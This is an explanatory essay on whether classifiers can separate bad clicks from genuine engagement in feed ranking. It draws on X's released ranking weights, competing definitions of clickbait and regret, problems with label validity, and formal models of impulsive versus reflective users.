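# Whether Classifiers Can Separate Bad Clicks from Genuine Engagement

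## How ranking systems learn from clicks

A ranking system is software that chooses the order in which a social media feed, search engine or video site shows items such as posts, articles, videos and web pages. There are nearly always far more items than anyone could look through, so the system chooses among them using records of which earlier items people clicked, liked, answered, shared or watched to the end. These actions are called engagement. Some engagement comes from people who got what they wanted, and some comes from people who were fooled by a headline or enraged by a post.

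A bad click is an engagement that should not count in favour of showing the item, though platforms, researchers and users disagree about which engagements qualify. The most familiar source is clickbait, meaning a headline, thumbnail or opening that attracts clicks by withholding or misrepresenting what follows. Most large platforms try to limit the damage with quality filters. These are classifiers (models that sort items into classes) whose output raises or lowers an item's rank based on its predicted quality or harm.

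Ranking systems use clicks, even though some are bad, as a proxy for value, which platforms can't measure directly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that arises in the normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Clicks are often a decent proxy because people tend to click on things they want. They are also very easy to collect, and according to the paper, behavioural data outnumber survey answers and human ratings by many orders of magnitude.

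### From candidates to a sorted feed

X, formerly Twitter, provides a detailed public example, having released the code behind its default feed in August 2026. The release included the weights in actual use, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, each request for a feed begins with a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are retrieved from the wider network because they look promising for that user. A model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of about sixty actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts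 the posts by their totals. It then makes some adjustments, such as discounting the second and third posts by the same author. Fifty posts remain, and the user's screen shows about 35 of them.

A ranking model learns from past behaviour to estimate how likely a person is to click an item. Each time the platform shows someone an item, it logs the person, the item and whether they clicked. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit these records. If someone clicks and then closes the page in disgust, the platform logs it like any other click unless it also records something else about the visit.

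With only three actions, the score of an item for a given user looks like this:

score = w1·P(click) + w2·P(like) + w3·P(reply) + quality terms

P(click) is the estimated probability that this user clicks on this item, and w1 is the weight the platform gives to a click. The other pairs of probabilities and weights work the same way. The quality terms are scores for the item itself, such as a deduction for probable clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination of this kind, and that the full version often has hundreds more terms. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and is about the closest public source to a consensus among insiders.

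Two invented posts cover the same council meeting, about whether to close one street to cars on Sundays. Post A is headlined "Council to ban cars from town centre", and post B is headlined "Council to discuss car-free Sundays on Mill Street". This example uses weights of 1 for a click, 2 for a like and 10 for a reply, and leaves out the quality terms for now. For one user, the model estimates a 20% chance of a click on post A, a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. For post B, the estimates are 8%, 3% and 1%.

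- Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.42
- Post B: 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.24

Post A, with the misleading headline, ranks well above the honest post, even though the user is three times as likely to like the honest one. Replies also help post A, and some of them may well be complaints about the headline. The model need not have made a mistake, because people do click on post A more often, and a better predictor of clicks would rank it first with more confidence.

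A platform can also add a quality term to the score. If a classifier puts the probability of clickbait at 0.9 for post A and 0.05 for post B, and the platform subtracts 0.3 times that probability from each score, post A falls to 0.15 and post B to 0.225, so their order flips. With a weight of 0.2, post A would still come first, by 0.24 to 0.23, and the reader would see the same order as before even though the classifier was right about both posts.

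Someone has to choose the weights, which is harder than it looks. In X's August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a given user will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many people therefore misread the code when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

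Weights also change over the years. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in a document from Twitter's 2023 release, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, so one reply equalled 54 likes. The 2026 ratio is ten to one. This doesn't show that X came to care less about replies, because the company had also changed the model that supplies the probabilities.

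Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms often want the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning whether users return, but that there is no agreed way to find them. Experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, so a company can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Past data give more precise estimates, but users and sessions differ in unobserved ways, and the resulting bias is hard to remove credibly.

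According to the same paper, the common claim that platforms "maximise engagement" can refer to four different uses of a metric. A metric can be a company-wide goal, such as daily active users. It can be a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the team checks against a holdout, a random group of users who did not get the new features. Staff can use it to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two. Or it can be a term in the ranking formula. A clickbait filter is added as a term in the formula, but it stays there only if the people who watch the other metrics allow it.

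### Four sources of evidence

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four sources that a platform can use to judge whether a click was good.

Engagement can be defined as any action a user takes on an item, including time spent watching it. It is an ambiguous signal. Someone who clicks "like" on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the event, the artist or the dress, and the log doesn't record which. A small share of users also often produces most of the engagement.

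A quality score is the same for every viewer and measures something clearly good or bad about an item, such as informativeness, toxicity or spam. It can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled, or a hand-written rule. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and ranks accordingly. A single score for all viewers can't reflect that one reader may enjoy what another considers junk. Human ratings also cost money, and Stray and colleagues warn that they can be noisy, inconsistent and biased by the choice of raters.

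In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one specific item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms typically show these surveys to a small random sample of users and impressions, so answers are sparse, but the sampling keeps the heaviest users from dominating the results. Platforms can also use a survey to ask whether the user valued the item, which a click alone doesn't establish.

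User controls are settings that change what the user will see later, such as blocking an account, muting a word, or asking for less of something. The workshop paper counts reports among them, although a report doesn't always affect the reporter's own feed. A like counts as engagement because other users can see it and it doesn't directly set what appears in the feed. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts, and some of those users are trying to reduce the reach of other people's posts.

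Working systems combine the four sources. Documentation of X's code on the site Mintlify gives the formula as the sum of each action's probability times its weight, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. X thus adds predicted use of these controls to the same sum as predicted likes. Likewise, a quality score may be based on raters' labels, user reports or survey answers, and it inherits the faults of whichever it uses.

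### The usual repair

*What are you optimizing for?*, a 2020 workshop paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, examined how large platforms had modified their ranking systems and found that designers tend to respond in three steps when a system promotes something they regret. First, they identify and define a category, such as "clickbait", after noticing, for example, that misrepresented videos draw people in for a few seconds at a time. Next, workers label examples, or users supply labels through flags and surveys, and a model is trained on the resulting dataset. Finally, the designers adjust the ranking. They may add the category to the training objective, favor product changes that make it rarer, or demote or remove individual items when the feed loads.

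Early attempts did not use a labelled dataset. Facebook and Yahoo used dwell time, which is how long a user stays on an item after opening it, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. The 2020 paper argues that such hand-made measures can't capture even a fairly simple and uncontroversial concept like clickbait. It argues that classifiers trained on human labels do better because they combine more human feedback with a more flexible model. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

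The paper itself calls the method "fundamentally reactive" because each problem gets its own repair, often after it has spread, and each repair takes months if not years. A repair can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a platform that stops optimising for clicks and starts optimising for time in the app may end up with less clickbait and more addiction. Designers also repair only the problems they notice, so their own social circles and moral views have too much influence on what gets repaired.

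A later version, by Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), also credits Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the two had already treated feeds as an alignment problem, that is, a problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. They argued that the big feeds optimise for numbers that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They expected work on this to help align future, far more general AI, because both need ways to learn human values from imperfect feedback, and feeds offer billions of users to test ideas on. They also blamed feeds for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. A commenter, Rohin, checked the four links supporting these claims and found two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and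 a paper on phones and cognitive capacity. He wasn't convinced that there was a major problem, or that there wasn't, and he pointed out that without a clear problem nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", and a note added to the post in October 2021 acknowledges this but says the main argument doesn't depend on those harms. That seems fair for the argument about general AI, but it does less to answer another commenter, an engineer on Netflix's recommender, who asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users' interests.

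### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter sorts. Precision is the share of the items it flags that really belong to the class. Recall is the share of the items in the class that it flags. Suppose a platform runs a clickbait classifier over 1,000 posts, of which 100 are clickbait:

| | Clickbait | Not clickbait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
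| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The filter sorted 940 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a filter that flags nothing would get 900 right.

A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. By JOPR's reading, X applies "high recall" spam filters to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and accepts that they will catch some innocent posts. It drops 26 of its checks for accounts the user does follow, because a false alarm would hide something the user had asked to see.

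The table assumes a good deal, so the question of whether classifiers can separate bad clicks from genuine engagement splits into three. The first is whether a bad click can be defined so that careful people would label the same cases alike and users would recognise the result as what they meant. The table depends on such a definition, because someone had to decide which 100 posts were clickbait. The second is whether a model, given a definition, can detect bad clicks from the evidence a platform has, or will keep missing 40 in every 100. The third is whether detection still works once it is used in ranking. Stray and colleagues observe that even a good metric changes its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it, as when instructors teach to the test. The 1,000 posts in the table come from people who did not yet have a filter to adapt to.

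## What counts as a bad click

A classifier's training labels depend on what the labeller thinks makes a click bad. At least five definitions are in use, and they overlap enough that people use one term for all of them. But even an ordinary click can be bad under one definition and not under another.

### Five definitions

On the narrowest definition, a bad click is a fake one, made by a bot or by a person paid to click. The platform has to label these clicks, using evidence about accounts, devices and networks that outsiders can't see. It may catch a crude bot within seconds, but paid people are harder to spot. Workers at a click farm, a business that sells clicks and likes made by hand, may browse a site for a while and sign up for its newsletter, so any single visit looks genuine. The fraud may become apparent only when the platform compares many accounts, or when someone finds the premises.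 A raid in Thailand in June 2017 found hundreds of phones and several hundred thousand SIM cards that a click farm was using to increase likes and views.

On a second definition, a click is bad if the headline, thumbnail or opening gave the user a false belief about what they would find. Anyone can label this by comparing the headline with the content before anyone clicks, and the user can confirm it soon after opening the item. People disagree about whether withholding information is enough. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, define clickbait as headlines and teasers that deliberately omit information to make readers curious, whether or not the article then delivers. One of their examples from Spanish-language news raises the question of whether coronavirus vaccination will be mandatory, which the article doesn't answer. Another invites readers to find out the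 day's price of the unofficial dollar in Argentina, and the article gives it. A third promises to explain how Africa eradicated polio and leads to a long, good article. All three count as clickbait, though only the first lets the reader down. *BaitWatcher* (2020), which presents a tool for spotting headlines that don't match their articles, is more lenient. It says clickbait may be acceptable if it represents the article accurately, and treats catchy headlines that misinform as the greater concern.

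A click is regretted if the user, looking back, would rather not have made it. Only the user can supply this label, so someone has to ask them, and their answer may change with time. A person might be happy when a video ends, sorry at midnight about the hour they spent on similar videos, and indifferent a week later. The definition yields a single label only if it specifies when to ask.

A click harms the user if it leaves them worse off, whether or not they ever agree. Someone else usually has to judge this, such as a clinician or a researcher with data on outcomes, and the harm may take months to appear. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for many people, but a feed with many of them could disproportionately harm someone with an eating disorder. When many videos together make a person ill, it may never be possible to attribute the harm to one click.

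Finally, a click can harm other people, usually by helping an item spread. Fact-checkers, paid raters and the people affected can all supply labels. Ordinary users can too, as when Facebook asked them in 2020, "Is this kind of post good for the world?" The person who clicked often can't judge the harm well, because they don't see where the item goes next. People can observe the harm only after the item has spread, and even then they may not be able to trace it.

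### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five cases. In each one, a real person acts of their own accord.

| Case | Fake? | User deceived about the item? | User regrets it? | Harms the user? | Harms others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a good article under a headline that withholds the answer | No | Only if withholding counts | Probably not | No | No |
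| Replies angrily to a false post | No | No, they can see that it is false | Depends on the person | Perhaps | Yes, if the reply helps the post spread |
| Watches a diet video while suffering from an eating disorder | No | No | Perhaps never | Yes, if it worsens the illness | No |
| Enjoys a celebrity item and thinks it worthless | No | No | Depends on the question | No, apart from lost time | No |
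| Enjoys a false rumour | No | No, though they are wrong about the facts | Only if they find out | Perhaps | Yes, if they pass it on and others act on it |

Every answer in the "fake" column is "no", which makes click fraud the boundary case. A platform with perfect fraud detection would still have to deal with all five people. Fraud also shows that a bad click differs from a bad item. If a publisher buys 10,000 clicks on an excellent article, the clicks are bad but the article is still excellent. The platform should remove those clicks from its records and rank the article on the remaining evidence. A quality filter that marked the article down would also hurt its readers.

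The definitions differ most on the diet video. The user wanted it, the thumbnail was honest and the user may never regret watching, so the click passes three of the tests, yet it could be the most harmful one in the table. The person who clicked on the rumour may be content while somebody else is harmed. Under a strict rule against withholding information, the click on the polio article counts as bad even though it harmed nobody.

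According to the literature review in *Click it or Leave it* (2026), scholars now distinguish information bait, which exploits curiosity, from rage bait, which provokes outrage to drive engagement. Rage bait need not deceive anyone. The person who replies angrily knows what the post is and may be glad to have corrected it, and other readers may learn something from the correction. But when a ranking formula weights replies as heavily as X's does, predicted angry corrections push the post up the feed, even though a reply can be sincere and useful without being a good reason to show people the post.

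There are two different reasons to ignore these clicks. Fake clicks and clicks won by deception are poor evidence of what people want, so removing them gives the platform a more accurate picture of its users. When a user clicks on a rumour and enjoys it, the click does reflect what they wanted, and a platform that discounts it has decided that something else matters more. Regretted clicks fall between the two, because the person's later judgement conflicts with their earlier choice.

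### One quality score for everyone

A quality score that is the same for every viewer can't work for the diet video, however accurate the classifier, because whether the video is bad depends on who is watching. Such a score works for a page full of malware, which is bad for everyone.

Suppose a diet video competes with a cookery video for the top place in two people's feeds. The cookery video scores 0.25 for both. The diet video scores 0.30 for a healthy viewer and 0.40 for a viewer with an eating disorder, who is more likely to watch it. The platform can lower the diet video's score, but only by the same amount for both viewers. To put the cookery video first for the ill viewer, it must subtract more than 0.15, which also moves the diet video out of first place for the healthy viewer, whom it wasn't harming. If the platform subtracts less than 0.05, both viewers still see the diet video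 first. Any amount in between is wrong for both, because the healthy viewer no longer sees the diet video first but the ill viewer still does.

The numbers are invented, but Meta's researchers found a similar pattern on Instagram. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reports that teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" posts than other teenagers. This broad category included prominent display of chests, buttocks or thighs as well as content about disordered eating. A Chinese-language account of the Reuters story by 段智恆 for the financial news site Anue gives the figures. The researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers in the 2023–24 school year and sampled what they saw over three months. Such posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 affected teenagers saw, against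 3.3% for the others. The posts didn't break Instagram's rules. The researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers may have gone looking for this material. Whether or not Instagram caused the distress, the exposure was concentrated among people whom a score averaged over all viewers would represent badly.

A platform could instead score each pair of viewer and item, but for the diet video it would have to guess who is ill. Stray and colleagues note that respect for privacy suggests a platform should not try to infer whether someone has a disease, even though early information and help might benefit them. They also ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to override someone's stated wish to watch dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos make it worse.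 They leave the question open, and better detection wouldn't settle it.

Limiting exposure is less intrusive than diagnosing people. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than lower the average for everyone. This fits the idea that the damage comes from watching many videos rather than one. Exposure is still a rough guide to harm, because a nutrition student and a person in relapse may watch the same number of videos.

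Even whether a headline withholds information depends partly on the reader. Mordecki and colleagues discuss a headline about an NBA game postponed because of a positive COVID-19 case. The headline omits a name, and whether that leaves a real gap depends on how much the reader cares about the NBA. They label such cases as not clickbait and, more generally, assume the knowledge of an average reader of the publication. Rules like these produce one label per headline but ignore differences between readers.

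### Testing the label

Psychologists and educators have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as depression or mathematical ability, and they have developed ways to check whether a measurement captures what they meant to measure. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applies these checks to the value that users get from recommendations. It uses five kinds of evidence from a standard handbook on testing, each of which can also be used to check a "bad click" label.

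Evidence based on content concerns whether a measurement covers the whole concept. Income alone is a poor measure of socio-economic status because it leaves out wealth. If annotators label bad clicks for a classifier by reading headlines, their labels can cover deception but not the diet video or the rumour. Milli and colleagues argue that platforms need to give users richer ways to respond, because there is good reason to doubt any measure of value built on clicks alone.

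Evidence about cognitive processes concerns why people did what they did. Twitter users sometimes marked a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or end a conversation, so a favourite didn't always mean that they valued the tweet. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022), a literature survey, warns that untrained crowd workers labelling data may look for offensive words instead of asking whether bullying took place, which would badly distort the labels. Annotators for *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020) judged 74.8% of the messages in a dataset to be aggressive, but by majority vote they considered only 10.5% of those to be cyberbullying. An annotator who flags every headline with a question mark as clickbait would make the same kind of mistake. Having annotators explain their thinking aloud as they label is one way to catch it.

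Evidence from internal structure shows whether the parts of a measurement fit together as expected. If a bad click means a deceived one, flatly misleading headlines should get the label more often than vague ones. Milli and colleagues ran this kind of check on their estimates of value, which they derived from behaviour on Twitter. When a user opened a notification, one version of their model lowered its estimate of the chance that the user valued it, which seemed wrong. They found that people often opened a notification before dismissing it with "See less often", probably because they needed to know what it was, and changed the model to allow for this. They carried out only this one of the five checks, so their paper is more useful as a guide to which questions to ask than as proof that their measure captured value.

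A designer can also compare the label with outside evidence. Clicks labelled as bad should tend to be ones users complain about in surveys, and the label shouldn't depend on the sex or race of the author.

The last kind of evidence is what happens when someone uses the measurement. A school that sorts pupils into classes with a mathematics test has reason to re-examine the test if the pupils learn no more than before. Likewise, a platform that demotes items that attract "bad clicks" has reason to re-examine the label if more users then complain or leave, even if the annotators agreed perfectly. A label for withheld answers could be consistent, easy to apply and well understood, and still do more harm than good if it leads the platform to demote articles like the one about polio.

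### When the label misses the experience

Harassment classifiers illustrate these problems. Platforms often train them on posts labelled by third parties. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such classifiers don't necessarily capture the experience of being harassed, because the classifier makes mistakes, the platform and its users may define harassment differently, and the effect of a message depends on context, such as the recipient's relationship with the sender or the stress they were already under. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't resolve the difference in definitions, and it could account for context only if the platform knew a great deal about people's lives.

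Kim, Razi and colleagues, in *You Don't Know How I Feel* (2021), compared how people label their own posts with how others label them. They sampled 2,000 posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app whose users choose a topic for each post, and excluded any that contained the word "bully". Users had filed 1,200 of these posts under Bullying. Five students then sorted the same posts into topics without knowing the users' choices, and identified 535 as bullying. At first the students couldn't agree on 352 of the posts, so they held a two-hour workshop and wrote a rulebook. Their agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The students now agreed with each other quite well, but their labels still differed greatly from those chosen by the people who wrote the posts.

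The difference carried over into the classifiers. With the same simple statistical method, models trained on the authors' labels found 72% of the posts that authors had filed under Bullying, while models trained on the students' labels found 29%. The models trained on the authors' labels were less precise, at 61% compared with 80%. The comparison favours the authors' labels because the researchers also used them to score the models. Choosing a topic for a post about one's life is also different from judging whether a particular message was harassment. The study therefore doesn't prove that the students were wrong, but it does show that high agreement among outsiders doesn't guarantee that their labels match what the people involved experienced.

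Platforms can ask users about their experience instead. Meta has surveyed users about what they encountered over the previous seven days, including bullying. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which recent changes to Instagram had made the bullying that users reported less severe but no less common. Counting the posts that a classifier flagged would not have revealed this. Nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta in 2021 that they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, according to The Indian Express' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude images*. A Meta spokesperson noted that the figure came from a survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts. That is a fair caution, but reviewers looking only at the posts couldn't have established which images were unwanted.

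### Agreeing on a narrow category

A platform doesn't need a complete theory of value before it filters anything. People who disagree about politics, celebrities and how to spend an evening can still agree that they don't want to be tricked into opening a page of adverts. If most people agree about a narrow category like this, a filter can be useful by acting only on that category.

However, they have to agree on which items belong to the category and agree that clicks on those items shouldn't count. Mordecki and colleagues made good progress on the first, reaching a kappa of 0.825 with a precise definition of clickbait. But the polio article fits that definition, and many readers would want their click on it to count.

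Fake clicks come closest to meeting both conditions. Hardly anyone would defend them except the people who buy and sell them, and whether a click is fake doesn't depend on taste. Most disputes are about evidence, such as whether a given account is a bot. Borderline cases include real users who coordinate to push an item up or down the ranking.

Deception is the next most suitable for a shared category, provided that it means misrepresentation and not just leaving something out. A reader, a publisher and a platform can all check a headline against its article, and they will usually agree. Regret is less suitable because each user is the authority on what they regret. Harm to the user depends on the person, and judging it sometimes means overruling them. People may agree about harm to others in extreme cases, but much less about which political rumours are false and how much damage they do.

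Stray and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good, because the system needs an objective. A rule against false news, for example, doesn't determine which true news to show. A filter partly avoids this problem, since the other terms in the ranking formula already determine what replaces a demoted item. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give the filter, and two people who agree that a headline is clickbait could still disagree about the weight.

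## When clicks and considered judgements disagree

Only the user can say whether they regret a click, and platforms rarely ask. A classifier trained on a platform's logs cannot always recognise regretted clicks, and an invented example shows when this is impossible.

### Two users with the same log

Ana and Ben see the same 100 posts and click the same 60. Ana chooses posts she wants to read, and each click is worth +1 to her. Ben clicks on impulse and would rather have been doing something else, so each click is worth −1 to him. Ana gains 60 from the session and Ben loses 60. The platform records only which posts they saw and clicked, so their logs are identical.

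A classifier computes its output from its input. Given identical logs, it has to treat Ana and Ben alike, and whichever label it gives them is wrong for one of the two. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If deliberate and impulsive users are equally likely to produce this log, then

P(impulsive | log) = P(impulsive)

and someone who has read the log knows no more about which kind of user produced it than someone who hasn't. A larger model would not help. Neither would a longer log, with 60,000 clicks on 100,000 posts, as long as Ana and Ben went on clicking alike. The platform still has to rank something, though. If it shows each of them ten more posts of the same kind, Ana gains 6 and Ben loses 6.

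To tell Ana and Ben apart, the platform needs to observe something that differs between them. It could ask them. It could look at decisions they make when calmer, such as whether to open the app at all. It could also experiment, for example by adding a five-second pause before a post opens. Ana might still open most of her 60 posts, while Ben might open only a few.

The platform could instead assume, for example, that anyone who clicks within a second of seeing a post is acting on impulse. That would distinguish the two users if Ben clicks faster than Ana and the platform records the timing, but the platform couldn't confirm from the log that fast clicks are bad. It could also resolve the ambiguity by assuming that people always want what they click, which would mean counting Ben as having gained 60.

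Survey answers from other people are useful only when they are related to something in the record, for example if people tend to regret one kind of post and not another. Suppose the platform trains a model on answers from thousands of Anas and an equal number of Bens, all with the same log. The model's best prediction for that log is the average value, which is zero and wrong for everybody. A better classifier therefore can't make up for evidence the platform never collected, although clicks may still be useful evidence.

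### A model of impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, extend the problem from single clicks to whole sessions. The platform in their model wants to make its users happy but observes only their behaviour. Greed therefore can't explain what goes wrong. Each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

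Four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value** (v̄) is the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it still wants to be there.
- **Span** (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another one. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing.
- **Moreishness** (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When one does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
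- **The outside option** (W) is what the user would have gained by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. For anyone who visits, therefore:

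expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v̄ = 1.5, q = 0.8 and W = 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
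| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Staff who watched only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of zero. They compare the abrupt exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

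Better content could have produced the same early rise. If moreishness stays at zero and span increases from 0.8 to 6/7, sessions also grow from five items to seven, but utility rises to 3.5 instead of falling to 0.5. Even the full distribution of session lengths may not separate good content from bad. A session's length depends on the sum of two waiting times, one governed by span and the other by moreishness, so swapping the two numbers doesn't change the distribution. For example, if the value is 5 and the outside option is 1, a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.2 give an average session of 5.25 items, worth 19.75. After the swap, the average length is the same but the session is worth only 1. The first case is Ana's and the second is Ben's, except that Ben now enjoys the first item or two.

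The paper also proves that the most engaging content can differ from the most useful content for only two reasons: it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value. The second reason doesn't require any impulse. A series of instructional videos that spreads one short lesson over many episodes keeps a sensible viewer watching because they still haven't learned what they came for. With no moreishness and an outside option of 1, a user consumes two items and gets a utility of 2 when the value is 2 and the span is 0.5, but consumes five items and gets a utility of 1 when the value is 1.2 and the span is 0.8.

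Making content more moreish isn't always worse for the user, because it may also make the content more enjoyable. Suppose that in the first row of the table, value rises by 0.8 for each unit of moreishness. Raising moreishness to 0.5 then lengthens the session from five items to six and increases utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Raising it further to 0.75 lengthens the session to eight items, but utility falls back to 2.5. Both increases raise engagement, but the first helps the user and the second hurts them.

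There are also conditions under which a platform can safely maximise engagement, namely that no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds α, and value always stays within β of some level v0, the user loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v0 + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best content available. Both terms shrink to zero as α and β do. However, a platform can't check these conditions with session data, since it observes neither quantity.

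Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. A platform can ask users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction eventually rises with length if span exceeds moreishness and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span, so the answers separate the two cases with exchanged numbers. The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. It shouldn't aim only to minimise the difference, because people who never visit have no unwanted time. It can also experiment with reminders to take a break, which should have little effect on people who are watching what they want but may shorten sessions considerably when the content is very moreish.

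The most doubtful assumption is that system 2 forecasts correctly. In the model, people stay away whenever a typical visit would leave them worse off, so nobody could gain by quitting. Yet the paper cites experiments in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. If visits had zero utility, that would explain why people were no less happy. That some seemed happier suggests that some people misjudge their visits or make them out of habit. If so, their repeat visits are weaker evidence of value than the model implies.

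### Users who always choose well

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, reach a more encouraging result with a different kind of user. In each round, their platform recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same average utility for everyone, which is 1 in the paper's main figures. Niche items appeal to only a few users. If 5% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 19 on average to a fan and −1 to anyone else, so its average over all users is zero. The platform measures engagement by whether the user takes an item and can't see how much they enjoy it.

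If fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by always recommending two popular items to everybody, so it never finds out who the fans are. The paper's alternative policy, PEAR, starts with one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, it updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value.

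PEAR reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3% on a platform that values only the current round. If the platform instead discounts each round by 1% relative to the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%. The loss is small because the experiment is short for most people and the popular item remains available throughout. The benefit to fans continues for as long as they use the platform.

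By the paper's formulas, a user who dislikes niche items gets 1.86 from a round with two popular items and 1.41 from a round with one popular and one niche item. Most users therefore lose a little during the experiment, but a few fans of niche items gain so much that the average rises. The paper also assumes that the rarer these fans are, the more they love niche items. If the fans liked niche items only mildly, the gain would be smaller.

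The two models differ most in what a choice means. In Besbes and colleagues' model, users always take the option with the highest utility, so someone who picks the niche item prefers it. Clicks show which option a user prefers but not by how much, and the platform can learn more by offering more variety. This model can't describe a user like Ben. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user may go on to the next item even though it makes them worse off, and offering more variety wouldn't by itself reveal this.

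The amount of engagement lost by fixing the problem differs as well. In the table above, if a platform switched from the most engaging content to the most useful, sessions would shrink by a third, from 7.5 items to 5. PEAR's small loss of engagement is a good reason to recommend more varied content, but it is weak evidence of how much engagement a platform would lose by discounting impulsive clicks.

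### What audits of X found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared a feed ranked by engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to be shown more like it.

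According to the study's preprint, first posted in 2023, readers liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The ranked feed contained angrier tweets, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. It left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17, although it also made them slightly happier. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

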